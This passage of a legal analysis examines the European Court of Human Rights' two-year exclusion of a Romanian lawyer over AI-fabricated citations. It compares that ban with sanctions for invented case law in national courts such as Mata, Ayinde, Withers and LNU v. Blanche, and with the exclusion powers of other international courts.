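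*Ferrara* offers some guidance by referring to "systematic or otherwise aggravated" conduct. The European Court of Human Rights' *Practical Guide on Admissibility Criteria* (2026), written by the Registry and not binding on the Court, extends this to lawyers who systematically file "abusive or negligent" applications, so persistent carelessness can be enough.

*Ferrara* shows what the Court meant by "systematic". The applicants had split the enforcement of Italian judgments into many separate proceedings, solely to multiply awards of legal fees to lawyers, and then lodged many near-identical applications in Strasbourg without mentioning the link between them. The 2018 ban also concerned a number of applications. The Romanian lawyer's known errors were all in her observations in one case. Her exclusion seems to extend "systematic" from many filings to many errors in a single filing, unless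 the Chamber classed her conduct as "otherwise aggravated". The press release uses neither expression.

News outlets covered the ban, including The Irish Times in *Lawyer barred from European court over 'numerous' errors in submissions* (2026), but there seems to be no legal commentary yet on how the Chamber applied the test.

### What carried the decision

The Chamber relied on the pattern of substantive errors, the complete lack of checks on some references and the prejudice to the administration of justice. The European Court of Human Rights says the Chamber reached its conclusion "all things considered", so it is unknown how much weight it gave each finding.

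Prejudice to the administration of justice is harm to a court's ability to do its work. The worst harm here would have been a judgment that relied on an invented precedent. The Chamber found the errors in time, so the harm was the extra work. It called that work incompatible with the Court's real functions, borrowing an expression that the European Court of Human Rights' guide uses for people who keep sending hopeless complaints and for manifestly abusive conduct by applicants or their representatives.

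Lost time alone can hardly amount to "exceptional circumstances". Single judges reject most of the applications the Court decides, and nobody suggests excluding the lawyers who filed them. The Court has treated its workload as decisive when someone set out to increase it. In *Zambrano v. France* (2021), the applicant used his website and YouTube to recruit people to send in an automatically generated form, and almost 18,000 applications arrived. His declared aim was to paralyse the Court, which rejected his application as an abuse. Nobody has accused the Romanian lawyer of a similar campaign.

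Suppose instead that a program in the Registry had flagged every false reference within a minute. The Court would have lost almost no time, but the Chamber still could not have trusted the next observations from a lawyer who files case law she hasn't looked up. Now suppose she had made one honest mistake that took a Registry lawyer two days to untangle. It would be strange to call that exceptional. The decision was therefore probably based mainly on the pattern of false references and her failure to check them, with the lost time as evidence that the errors had consequences.

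The lawyer had a duty to check each reference. She could object that a count of errors is a poor guide to how badly a lawyer behaved, because a chatbot can produce twenty false references in one answer. Before AI, a lawyer would have had to invent each case separately, whereas now all twenty may result from one decision to paste in a text without checking it. But she had a chance to catch the problem at every reference, and a careful lawyer would have distrusted the whole draft after the first HUDOC search that found nothing.

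### If such filings become common

"Exceptional" can mean rare or serious, and the European Court of Human Rights seems to read it as serious. In the Ukrainian detention cases of Volozhanin and Znakovan, the Court treated the volume of similar applications as a reason to expect more care from lawyers. By the same logic, a large number of AI-drafted observations would count against a careless lawyer. If "exceptional" meant rare, it would become harder to exclude any lawyer for filing invented case law as more lawyers did it.

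The Chamber measured the lawyer against what a reasonably competent lawyer should do, so failing to check references could still be a serious departure from professional standards even if many lawyers make the same mistake.

The procedure is a more practical limit on exclusions. If 2% (an invented rate) of the 1,179 applications that Chambers decided in 2025 had involved observations like hers, the Court would have faced up to 24 exclusion proceedings that year, each requiring comments, a proposal and a decision. The public knows of two exclusions across all its cases since 2018.

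Rule 44D requires a proposal from a Chamber, so a three-judge committee that finds invented cases apparently cannot propose an exclusion itself. Committees handled most of the roughly 9,900 applications that neither single judges nor Chambers decided in 2025. If invented cases become more common, the Court will probably have to rely on quicker measures for most lawyers and keep exclusion for the worst cases.

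### Two years against a permanent ban

The permanent ban of 2018 was based on suspected forgery and on applications made on behalf of dead people. The guide lists falsified documents and false identities as examples of the most serious and blatant ways to mislead the Court. Carelessness is less serious than forgery because a forger means to deceive. Judges in Strasbourg also can't easily check a certificate from a war zone, while anyone can look up a judgment on HUDOC.

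A lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases but files their output unchecked takes a deliberate risk. The press release contains no finding on whether the Romanian lawyer knew this when she filed. If she did, her conduct was closer to recklessness than to an oversight, though still well short of fraud.

The more serious conduct therefore brought the longer ban, as it should. It is harder to tell whether two years is the right length, because Rule 44D sets no scale, there is no published fixed-term exclusion to compare it with, and the Court has not explained why it chose two years over, say, six months. The effect also depends on the lawyer's practice, since a two-year ban could ruin someone who lives on Strasbourg cases but might barely affect someone who brings one every few years.

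Proportionality normally also requires asking whether a milder measure would have achieved the same aim. The press release does not show that the Chamber considered one.

### The milder measures

The Court had several other options, though some would have done more harm to the applicants than to their lawyer.

| Measure | Source | What it requires | Who mainly bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all or part of the observations | Rule 36 § 4 (b) | Abusive, frivolous, vexatious, misleading or long-winded submissions | The applicants |
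| Take any appropriate steps | Rule 44B | A party has disobeyed an order | Usually the applicants |
| Draw inferences | Rule 44C | A party has withheld evidence or information, or not participated effectively | The applicants |
| Remove the lawyer from one case | Rule 36 § 4 (c) | Exceptional circumstances and a chance to comment | The lawyer, and clients who have no other |
| Refuse legal costs | Article 41 of the Convention | A violation and a claim for costs | The applicants or the lawyer, depending on their fee agreement |
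| Warn the lawyer | No specific rule | Nothing beyond a letter | Nobody directly |
| Refer the matter to the bar | No separate rule | A bar willing to act | The lawyer |
| Reject the application | Article 35 § 3 (a) of the Convention | Abuse of the right of application | The applicants |

The judges could also have ignored the false citations and applied the correct case law. This would have required no formal order, but the applicants would have lost any arguments that relied on those citations.

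Refusing the false passages fits the facts well. The power to do this, now in Rule 36, survived the 2022 amendment. The word "misleading" describes the submissions, not the lawyer's state of mind, so an invented judgment seems to qualify even if she believed it was real. The president of the Chamber may also make any other appropriate order, and could tell the lawyer to file a corrected version with a HUDOC link for every reference. However, this measure would not stop her from filing similar text in her next case.

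Rules 44A to 44C are a poor match for fabricated citations. The duty to cooperate in Rule 44A has no penalty of its own, and Rule 44B would apply only if, say, a president ordered corrected observations and none arrived. Inferences under Rule 44C make sense for facts. If an applicant withholds a medical report, the judges may suspect that it would not have helped. But they can infer nothing from an invented precedent about how the state treated the applicant. The consequences can also be severe, since according to the guide the Court may even strike out the application.

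Removing the lawyer from this case alone would have matched the scope of the errors, which appeared in a single set of observations, and the applicants would have kept their other lawyer. This measure also requires exceptional circumstances, so it would formally have been no easier to justify. The best argument for the wider exclusion is that removal from one case would not have protected her other clients or the judges reading her work in other cases before the Court.

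Reducing costs is an imprecise way to penalise a lawyer, because the client may bear the loss. If the applicants won, the Court could fairly treat hours spent on false citations as an unnecessary cost. Suppose a lawyer claims €4,000, including €1,500 for the observations, and the Court refuses the €1,500. If the client has already paid the lawyer, the client loses that money. If the lawyer agreed to take only what the Court awards, the lawyer loses it. If the applicants lose the case, there is no award to reduce. The Court recovers nothing for its own time in any of these situations, and no rule on representation or conduct expressly lets it fine a lawyer.

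A warning would have been the easiest option. The Court already gives warnings when applicants insult it. Under *Chernitsyn v. Russia* (2006), it does not reject the application if the applicant stops after a formal warning, withdraws the remarks or apologises. The same approach to a first set of AI errors would give careless lawyers one chance. The Registry would have to keep a record that all five Sections could see, or a lawyer could receive several first warnings. However, a warning is most useful to someone who does not know the rule, and lawyers can be expected to know that the cases they cite must exist.

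Referring the matter to a Romanian bar could hurt the lawyer more than exclusion, because a national suspension would stop her work in Romania as well. It could also achieve nothing, since the Court cannot make a bar act. Who makes the complaint also matters, because under the guide the Court itself monitors whether applicants follow its procedure. A government that threatens an applicant with disciplinary proceedings over their compliance may, according to the guide, breach Article 34, which forbids states to hinder applications. Threats against the applicant's lawyer raise a similar concern, which a referral by the Court would largely avoid.

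### Rejecting the application for abuse

Applicants suffer most if the European Court of Human Rights rejects their application, and the Court describes rejection for abuse as an exceptional measure. When deciding whether there was abuse in *Volozhanin and Znakovan*, the Court asked whether the false information concerned the "very core of the case", whether the applicants had explained it sufficiently and whether they had acted intentionally. Information belongs to the core if it could decisively influence the ruling on admissibility, the merits or compensation.

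The false detention dates easily met that test because both men would have received too much compensation. Znakovan's compensation would have covered the whole period up to the Court's judgment. Nobody confessed, so the Court inferred intention from the applicants' silence, the money they stood to gain and the involvement of professional lawyers in a simple question of fact.

Znakovan's lawyer had also filed observations that were largely identical to those he had written for other clients and that answered arguments the Ukrainian Government had not made. The Court noted this but rejected the application because of the unexplained false dates. Boilerplate alone, whether written by a lawyer or a chatbot, would therefore probably not amount to abuse.

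Invented case law would probably not meet the test either. The Court gave the misquotation of a Constitutional Court decision in *Çağil v. Türkiye* (2025) as an example of something outside the core. The Court can check its own judgments more easily than a national court's, so a false Strasbourg reference should be even less likely to affect the outcome. Parties also have more freedom in argument than in stating facts, and the Court can reject an argument without treating it as abusive. The Romanian lawyer gave an incomplete explanation, and the press release reports no finding that she meant to mislead anyone.

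The warning in *Bekauri* about negligent misuse leaves the Court some room to reject an application without proof of intent. But the lawyers in that case had failed to report a reduced sentence that removed the basis of the complaint, whereas false citations do not remove the basis of a genuine complaint.

Rejection would also punish the wrong people, because applicants normally answer for what their representative does, even if they cannot read the language of the observations. In *Mamić v. Croatia* (2024), the Court rejected the applications in full although the abuse directly concerned only one of several complaints. ECHR Blog (2024) called it "problematic" that the Court had rejected a petition under Article 35 § 3 (a) and Article 17, the Convention's ban on abusing its rights.

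Blame alone does not easily explain the two outcomes of 2026. In March, the Court rejected applications that contained intentionally false facts, and the lawyers kept the right to appear before it. In November, the President excluded a lawyer for careless errors of law, but the application was apparently not rejected. The number of errors may explain the difference, since each Ukrainian application depended on one false period of detention. The Chamber in March may also have thought that rejection was enough. Still, these two results alone could suggest that a lawyer risks more by relying on a chatbot than by misstating the length of a client's detention.

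### Independence and the choice of a lawyer

Lawyers before the Court argue against governments and sometimes ask it to abandon its earlier rulings. They can do this properly only if they don't fear losing their right to appear. The Court has protected lawyers' freedom to argue their cases when national judges have restricted it. In *Kyprianou*, the Grand Chamber found that the five-day prison sentence also breached the defence lawyer's freedom of expression, because so severe a penalty could deter other lawyers from defending their clients. In *Morice*, it protected public criticism of judges. In *Pisanski v. Croatia*, the European Court of Human Rights (2024) examined an advocate's fine for contempt of court as a question of free expression.

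These cases offer the Romanian lawyer little help with the invented judgments and paragraphs. A citation of a nonexistent case is not an opinion, and lawyers can make any legitimate argument without one.

Her misuse of real cases is harder to judge than the fabricated citations, because lawyers often stretch precedents, and one who cites a judgment that the Chamber considers unhelpful may simply read it differently. The Chamber counted only case law that was irrelevant or "plainly contradicted" her argument, a fairly high bar. If a future Chamber lowered it, cautious lawyers might avoid new readings of old judgments, which is largely how the Convention has developed. An exclusion is easier to defend when it rests mainly on invented cases and paragraphs, because there is no interpretation to argue about.

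Applicants also have an interest in choosing their own lawyer. In *Dvorski v. Croatia* (2015), according to the European Court of Human Rights' summary, police refused to let a lawyer hired by a suspect's parents represent him during questioning. The Grand Chamber found a breach of the right to a fair trial. An applicant in Strasbourg is less vulnerable than a suspect in a police station and has time to find another lawyer. But a client who has worked with a lawyer for years may want to keep her even after hearing about the false citations.

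The President could perhaps have respected that choice by excluding the lawyer only from new cases. Her existing clients would then have kept her, but the Court would have had to keep checking every reference she filed for them.

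## How national courts punish fabricated citations

The European Court of Human Rights barred the Romanian lawyer from appearing before it for two years. National courts have dealt with far more lawyers who filed invented case law, and few of them lost the right to appear before any court.

### The number of cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had found 2,334 court decisions about AI-fabricated material by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The best available breakdown comes from Vaquill, a company that sells US legal data, which downloaded his database on 12 October, when it held 2,184 cases. The United States accounted for 1,492 of them, or 68%, and dozens of other countries for the rest. People representing themselves were responsible for 885 of the US cases and lawyers for 587. They are also the majority worldwide,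 according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

Charlotin told Robert that US court information is easier to obtain, which partly explains the American share. Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on made-up material. He also includes some decisions in which the use of AI was only alleged. He can't include false citations that nobody noticed, or that a judge ignored without comment.

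Many entries in the database record only a warning or an order to explain, rather than a punishment. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 116 marked as leading to a professional sanction and 158 listing a sum of money. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so these figures cannot show how often its use causes problems or how often those problems are penalized.

Counts of British cases depend heavily on the method used. The barrister Matthew Lee's list of confirmed and suspected UK cases grew from 76 on 3 September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 on 28 October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 up to late November (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Bureau Trawl Shared With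 Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales*). The Bureau's total also includes other problems with AI, such as a police officer's use of Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement.

### Warnings, training and fines

Some courts require lawyers to improve their practices instead of fining them. In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer who had filed unchecked AI citations to take a course on AI and set up procedures at her firm to prevent a repeat. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports no fine.

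Spain's Constitutional Court was almost as lenient in September 2024, although the errors were much worse. A lawyer had cited 19 of its decisions, with quotations, in a fundamental rights complaint, and all 19 were invented. He blamed a database but offered no evidence. According to Charlotin, the court considered it irrelevant whether the citations came from AI, a database or the lawyer's imagination, because he had to check them anyway. Because he had no earlier offences, it gave him a formal warning instead of a fine. It also referred him to the Barcelona bar.

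Fines became the usual American response after *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. The opposing lawyer and the judge could not find seven of the cases cited. When the judge ordered copies, the lawyer who had cited them asked ChatGPT to summarise the cases and filed the results as excerpts. The judge found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a single $5,000 penalty on them and their firm together. The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) wrongly describes the penalty as $5,000 each.

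The typical sum has stayed low, with Vaquill finding a median of $3,000 among the US lawyer entries that had a dollar figure. The highest was $110,204 in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where lawyers had deleted the fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law based on them. The judge called this a cover-up. These figures include awards of the other side's legal fees, so they mix punishment with compensation.

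### *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*

On 6 June 2025, the High Court of England and Wales considered the conduct of two sets of lawyers together, using its power to enforce lawyers' duties to the court.

In the first case, a trainee barrister drafted a claim that the London Borough of Haringey should house a man named Ayinde while it reviewed his homelessness application. She cited five cases that do not exist. One had the reference number of a real dispute about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law "requires" councils to provide such housing, but the statute says they "may" provide it.

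Haringey's solicitor asked for copies of the five cases on 4 February 2025 and wrote again two weeks later to say they did not exist. The barrister never provided copies. She drafted a reply calling the mistakes "cosmetic errors" and denying any obligation to explain them, and the law centre that had instructed her sent it on 5 March.

Her explanations kept changing. In April, according to the judge who first dealt with the matter, she said she had dragged one reference from a list she kept alongside a box of photocopied cases. He pointed out that nobody can photocopy a case that does not exist, and ordered her and the law centre to pay Haringey £2,000 each. She later denied mentioning a box and said her research was all electronic. The evening before the High Court hearing, she added that she might have relied on AI summaries in internet search results without realising what they were. By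 then she had deleted the list on a senior colleague's advice, so the court could not examine it. She had also cited non-existent cases in a county court.

In the second case, Mr Al-Haroun claimed £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. His side cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. Many of the others did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the point they were cited for. Al-Haroun had done the research himself with publicly available AI tools, and his solicitor had used it without checking. One of the invented decisions was attributed to the judge who would read it. The High Court took this as a sign that the solicitor had not meant to deceive, since such an attempt was bound to fail. The solicitor admitted the mistake, apologised, reported himself to his regulator and gave up litigation work.

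The High Court of Justice set out what a court can do in such cases. From mildest to most severe, the main options are:

1. Criticise the lawyer publicly.
2. Make a costs order, including one that makes the lawyer personally pay for work the other side did unnecessarily.
3. Strike out the case.
4. Refer the lawyer to the professional regulator.
5. Start proceedings for contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison.
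6. Refer the matter to the police, if the lawyer may have deliberately tried to pervert the course of justice. The maximum sentence is life.

Contempt requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true, so carelessness is not enough. Referral to the police can lead to prison. Long before chatbots, a barrister went to prison for 12 months after arranging for someone else to put a fake authority before a court.

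When choosing among these options, the English court considers how the false material came before it, whether the lawyer gave an immediate and truthful explanation, what the lawyer did to limit the damage, and how much time the court and the other side lost. It said that criticism alone would rarely be enough "save in exceptional circumstances". In Strasbourg, Rule 44D instead requires exceptional circumstances before a lawyer can be excluded. However, the English presumption against criticism alone mostly leads to a regulator's investigation, not straight to a ban.

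The court found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings on either of the two explanations it thought possible. Either she had knowingly included fake cases, or she had used AI and untruthfully denied it in a signed witness statement. The court decided not to start proceedings because she was very junior, she had already faced public criticism, and a contempt case against her alone could not settle whether her chambers had trained and supervised her properly. It referred her to the Bar Standards Board and the solicitors in both cases to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. It cleared a paralegal who had only passed messages on.

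At that stage, none of these lawyers lost the right to appear in court. The court's list of powers does not include suspension, so an English judge who wants a lawyer to stop practising has to persuade a regulator to act.

### Refusing to answer the argument

A court can also decline to address text containing fabricated citations, as the Austrian Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof) did in *14 Os 95/25i* (2025). A court in Graz had convicted a man of bringing almost three kilograms of a synthetic drug from Romania to Austria and selling it. The Supreme Court answered several arguments in his appeal one by one and rejected them all, noting that one relied on a witness who had never testified at the trial.

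The court refused to answer the rest of the appeal, which was full of false references to supposed evidence in the file and to Supreme Court decisions. Most of those decisions did not exist, or at least did not concern the stated subject. The judges concluded that "so-called artificial intelligence" had written the text, apparently without a lawyer checking it. They found that this part fell far short of the requirement that such an appeal state its grounds clearly and at a level of argument suited to the highest court.

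The Austrian Supreme Court did not penalize the lawyer in its decision. The client lost the appeal and has to pay its costs. He might have lost anyway, since the arguments the judges did answer were weak, but a competent lawyer might have found a better one. In *Austrian Supreme Court Gives AI-generated Appeal Short Shrift*, Hanschitz (2026) notes that the judges cited the lawyers' code and earlier disciplinary case law, and reads this as a hint to the bar to act.

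Striking out a case over fabricated citations is easier to justify when the lawyer and the client are the same person. In the 2025 English case *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority*, a former solicitor appealing against his removal from the profession cited 25 non-existent cases. The judge struck out the appeal as an abuse of process.

### Losing the right to appear

American judges can go further than English ones because US courts control who appears before them. In 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over five citations that ChatGPT made up. According to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*, she wrote that fabricating authority calls for much more than "reprimands and modest fines".

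The closest match to the Strasbourg exclusion is *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a sanctions order issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi on 8 June 2026. A lawyer was suing the city over unpaid fees. The city's lawyer, from Texas, cited four invented cases, and the plaintiff's lawyer, from Louisiana, cited two. Neither was a member of the Mississippi bar, so each needed special permission to act and a local lawyer to sign alongside them.

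The judge barred both from taking any case in her court for two years and fined the Texan $3,500 and the Louisianan $2,500. Both had admitted using AI without checking it. The Louisianan said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but the judge did not believe her, given how much publicity the problem had received. The Texan was a partner at a firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify what its research software produced, and she had attended training that covered AI. The judge found that both had acted in bad faith.

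The two local lawyers admitted that they had signed without reading, and they reported themselves to the Mississippi bar. They still had to pay $1,000 each and leave the case, so both clients had no lawyer and 60 days to find one. The judge acknowledged the hardship but considered the misconduct more important. The applicants in Strasbourg avoided this hardship because they kept their second representative.

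Five days earlier, in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit had suspended the two California immigration lawyers for six months. Their opening brief cited two invented cases and put false quotations into two real ones, and their reply brief misrepresented more real cases. One lawyer told the court that the invented cases were typing errors and offered real ones with similar names, "Udo" for "Eduardo" and "Lai" for "Lay", but these did not support the argument. At the hearing, his colleague said three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded a few minutes later, under more questions, that it was "possible".

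An employee without a law licence had written the briefs, and neither lawyer had read the cases cited in them. The judges said this was enough to breach the rules, with or without AI, because a lawyer who signs a brief vouches for what it cites. But they said the penalty was severe because of the dishonesty that followed, and that a prompt disclosure and apology might have led to a lighter one. The two lawyers also had to send the order to their clients, their opponents and the judge in every pending case. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must declare in each filing, under penalty of perjury, whether AI was used.

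Their clients still won the case. In their written reply, the government's lawyers had not pointed out the false citations, and the court granted the petition based on other material.

A lawyer suspended by one court can still work elsewhere, but a regulator can suspend the lawyer's licence. In November 2023 a disciplinary judge in Colorado suspended a lawyer's licence for a year and a day in *People v. Crabill*. The lawyer had to serve 90 days, with the rest on hold during two years of probation. According to Vaquill, he had found out about the fake cases before a hearing, said nothing and then blamed an intern. In April 2026 California's State Bar charged two lawyers over AI citations, and a third accepted terms that included a short suspension, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *AI Hallucinations Put Three California Lawyers In State Bar Crosshairs* (2026).

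Regulators can be strict even with lawyers who are honest about their mistakes. A lawyer in Victoria, Australia, gave a court a list of cases produced by the AI module in his office software. He apologised unconditionally, and the judge accepted the apology. In August 2024 the judge nevertheless referred him to the regulator, stressing that the referral was not meant as punishment. Thirteen months later, as Charlotin records, the regulator barred him from running his own practice and put him under supervision for two years.

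### The defence that the law was right anyway

Lawyers caught citing invented cases often say that their legal point was correct and that real cases support it. In *Ayinde*, the barrister's counsel compared the citations to a mislabelled tin with the right contents. The High Court replied that this missed the point and showed "a worrying lack of insight".

The defence is somewhat persuasive about harm, because a judge who reads a true statement of law with a false reference is less likely to reach the wrong result than one who reads a false statement. In *Thomas v. Commissioner*, a 2024 case described by Charlotin, the US Tax Court struck out a memorandum but did not fine the lawyer, partly because it stated the law accurately.

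Most judges have been unsympathetic to this defence. The Alabama judge gave the best reason, which is that lighter penalties for lawyers whose conclusions were right would encourage those already sure of their conclusions to let AI fill in the references. They would find out whether they were right only after filing. The Romanian lawyer could not have used this defence for all her errors anyway, because some of the real authorities she cited plainly contradicted her.

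### Do the penalties deter anyone?

Recorded US cases involving lawyers have increased since *Mata* despite the penalties, though the increase might have been larger without them. Vaquill counts 4 such entries in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Far more lawyers were also using AI by the end of that period. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students and recent graduates working at firms for the summer of 2026 used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

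More recently the numbers have fallen. Robert gives worldwide totals of 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. At that rate, the full fourth quarter would have about 200. That figure will probably grow because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. He added 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the fourth-quarter total, so some must have come from earlier quarters.

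Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI, not to fear of punishment. Some of it may also reflect a change in the type of error. The Ninth Circuit warned that lawyers and judges are less likely to notice a real case cited for the wrong point than a case that does not exist. If newer tools miscite real cases more often and invent cases less often, the count would fall faster than the total number of citation errors.

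Individual cases are more discouraging. The Louisiana lawyer in *Withers* apologised at a hearing on 20 January 2026, but in mid-March she filed invented cases and statutes in a bankruptcy court, which sanctioned her in April. The Mississippi judge had not yet announced a penalty when she made that filing, so the episode shows that a public hearing did not stop her, but it doesn't show that a ban would have failed. The same judge had ordered another lawyer to pay more than $20,000 in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025). The lawyers in *Withers* had already filed their invented cases by then, so those filings are not evidence against deterrence either.

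A Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) describes a senior Crown prosecutor in England who cited a nonexistent case to the High Court in 2026, after *Ayinde*. She had apparently taken it from an AI answer to an internet search, and two judges called her explanation unsatisfactory.

These cases all involve people whom the threat of punishment did not stop. No database records the lawyers who read about a suspension and then checked their citations. A proper test would compare similar courts before and after one of them imposed a heavy penalty, and would require data on how many filings in each were drafted with AI. Nobody seems to have done this. Fear of punishment is also unlikely to have much effect on lawyers who don't realise they are taking a risk, although judges increasingly refuse to believe that any lawyer is still unaware of it.

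### The Strasbourg exclusion beside the national cases

| Case | Known errors | Candour | Penalty | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish Constitutional Court, 2024 | 19 invented decisions | Blamed a database without evidence | Warning, referral to the bar | None |
| *Mata*, 2023 | 7 cases that the judge could not find | False statements to the court | $5,000, shared | None |
| *Ayinde*, 2025 | 5 invented cases | Denied using AI, changed her account | £2,000 in costs, referral to the regulator | None |
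| *Al-Haroun*, 2025 | 18 invented cases among 45 citations | Admitted, reported himself | Referral to the regulator | None |
| Austrian Supreme Court, 2025 | Numerous, not counted | Not stated | Part of the appeal unanswered | None |
| *Withers*, local lawyers, 2026 | Signed the filings unread | Admitted, reported themselves | $1,000 each, removal from the case | Rest of the case |
| *Crabill*, 2023 | Number not given | Blamed an intern | Licence suspended | A year and a day, 90 days served |
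| *LNU*, 2026 | 2 invented cases, plus false quotations and misused cases | Repeated denials | $2,500 each, suspension from one court | 6 months |
| *Withers*, drafting lawyers, 2026 | 4 and 2 invented cases | Admitted AI use, but the judge disbelieved parts | $3,500 and $2,500, barred from one court | 2 years |
| Strasbourg, 2026 | "Numerous", not counted | Admitted AI use, understated the lack of checks | Excluded from one court | 2 years |

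The Romanian lawyer's two-year exclusion is the longest court ban in the table, and four times what the Ninth Circuit gave two lawyers who had repeatedly misled it. She was more candid than they were, and the published account of her case contains no finding of bad faith like the one in *Withers*, so her exclusion looks severe by comparison.

However, the length of a ban is only a rough guide to how much it harms a lawyer. The Texan in *Withers* said it was the only Mississippi case she had ever handled, so a two-year ban from that court may do her little harm beyond embarrassment. The California firm mainly does immigration work, and the Ninth Circuit hears immigration appeals from its home state, so a six-month ban there could harm it more. The American lawyers also had to pay fines, which the Strasbourg rules do not expressly allow. A court that can fine lawyers, order training and require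 a signed declaration with every filing has less need for a long ban.

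## What other international courts can do about a lawyer's misconduct

American courts admit the lawyers who appear before them, so a judge in Mississippi could bar two of them from her court for two years. International courts have less power to punish lawyers because, as Obreja pointed out, a lawyer's right to practise comes from a national bar or government body. An international court can refuse to hear the lawyer again, but it can't cancel the licence.

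Lawyers at these courts often have to follow two sets of rules. Tsilonis's *The Code of Professional Conduct for Counsel* gives the example of a Greek lawyer at the International Criminal Court, who must obey Greece's Lawyers' Code of 2013 and its 1980 ethics regulation as well as the court's own code. Judges from different countries also have different ideas about what counts as misconduct. According to *Ethical Conduct in International Criminal Courts*, Rosalyn Higgins, a British judge at the International Court of Justice, was deeply disturbed when lawyers introduced a new argument or document too late for the other side to respond. Her colleagues from civil law countries, whose legal systems rest mainly on codes, approached lawyers' conduct differently. Invented judgments should cause less disagreement, since no legal tradition approves of them.

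### When a court hands a lawyer over to the bar

A court that can't suspend or revoke a lawyer's licence might ask the bar to act, but it needs a rule that allows this. The International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals is a UN court that finishes the work of the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. Its *Decision on Appeal of Decision on the Suitability of Referral* (2026) concerns a judge who went further than his court's rules permitted.

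In February 2025 a judge at the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals charged an American defence lawyer with contempt, alleging that he had unauthorised contact with protected witnesses while representing a client. The case has not yet gone to trial. Of 34 alleged violations, the judge sent nine for prosecution, left four for a later decision on discipline, gave warnings about 15 and dropped six. Contempt at the Mechanism carries up to seven years in prison, a fine of up to €50,000, or both.

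Before trying such a case itself, the Mechanism must consider handing it to a state. The United States replied that it had found no clear legal basis for a prosecution and that any time limit had very likely expired. But the State Bar of California, where the lawyer is licensed, said it had jurisdiction. North Carolina, where he is also licensed, might then impose a matching penalty.

In November 2025 a second judge sent the case to the California bar. He reasoned that the bar's penalties would affect the lawyer's livelihood and reputation, whereas the Mechanism's own sanctions might be too weak at this stage. The Mechanism is winding down, so a ban from appearing before it does a lawyer little harm.

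The appeal judges overturned this on 24 August 2026. They held that the Mechanism's Statute allows it to refer a case only for a criminal trial in a national court, and that the second judge had in effect undone the first judge's decision to bring charges. They told him to check whether the United States or, if not, another state could prosecute.

A Mechanism judge who finds that a lawyer committed misconduct may also report it to the lawyer's home bar, if the Mechanism's President approves. The bar then decides what to do about the licence, but the Mechanism has to make its own finding first, much as the European Court of Human Rights does under Rule 44D.

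The Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC) is a UN-backed tribunal for Khmer Rouge crimes. Under the rule quoted on the ECCC's *Misconduct of lawyer* page, its judges may sanction a lawyer or refuse to hear one after a warning, and may refer misconduct to the professional body. More unusually, a foreign lawyer disciplined by the Cambodian bar can appeal to the tribunal's own judges, in its Pre-Trial Chamber.

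### The courts of the European Union

The European Union's two courts in Luxembourg, the Court of Justice and the lower General Court, can exclude a lawyer, but only from the current case.

Article 46 of the EU Court of Justice's rules, in an older consolidated version, covers lawyers whose conduct is incompatible with the court's dignity or with "the proper administration of justice", and lawyers who use their rights for purposes other than the intended ones. The judges must tell the lawyer about their concerns. If they write to the lawyer's home authorities, they must send the lawyer a copy.

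The judges can also exclude the lawyer at any time by a reasoned order, after hearing the lawyer and the Advocate General, a member of the court who gives independent opinions on cases. The order takes effect at once. The case then stops for a period set by the President so that the client can find another lawyer. The judges can later rescind the order.

Article 55 of the EU General Court's rules is almost the same, but it expressly covers conduct towards the President, a judge or the Registrar, and it doesn't require the judges to hear an Advocate General. The pause in proceedings matters in this court because parties can't represent themselves. Without it, a client could miss a deadline because nobody was entitled to file anything.

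Invented case law would easily fall under these provisions. Neither article requires exceptional circumstances or an intention to deceive, so the threshold is lower than in Strasbourg. But exclusion would not stop a lawyer from filing the same sort of text in another case the next day. The Strasbourg rules had the same gap before 2022.

The Luxembourg rules also give the decision to the judges hearing the case. In the Court of Justice's rules, "Court" means the formation handling the matter, which could be as few as three judges. Unlike in Strasbourg, nobody outside that formation has to approve the order.

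Immunity might also be an obstacle for a bar that wanted to follow up. Both sets of rules give lawyers immunity for what they say or write about the case or the parties, and a lawyer could argue that this covers false citations. The judges can waive the immunity if doing so won't hinder the proceedings. It presumably doesn't block all professional discipline, because then there would be little point in writing to the lawyer's home authorities.

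The Unified Patent Court, which a group of EU states set up to hear patent disputes, borrowed much of this wording. Under *Rule 291*, as published by IPPT, it can exclude a representative from a case after giving them a chance to be heard, and breaking the court's code of conduct is an additional ground. Bird & Bird's *A guide to the UPC and the UP*, a law firm's handbook, contrasts this with most member states, where only professional bodies can sanction lawyers.

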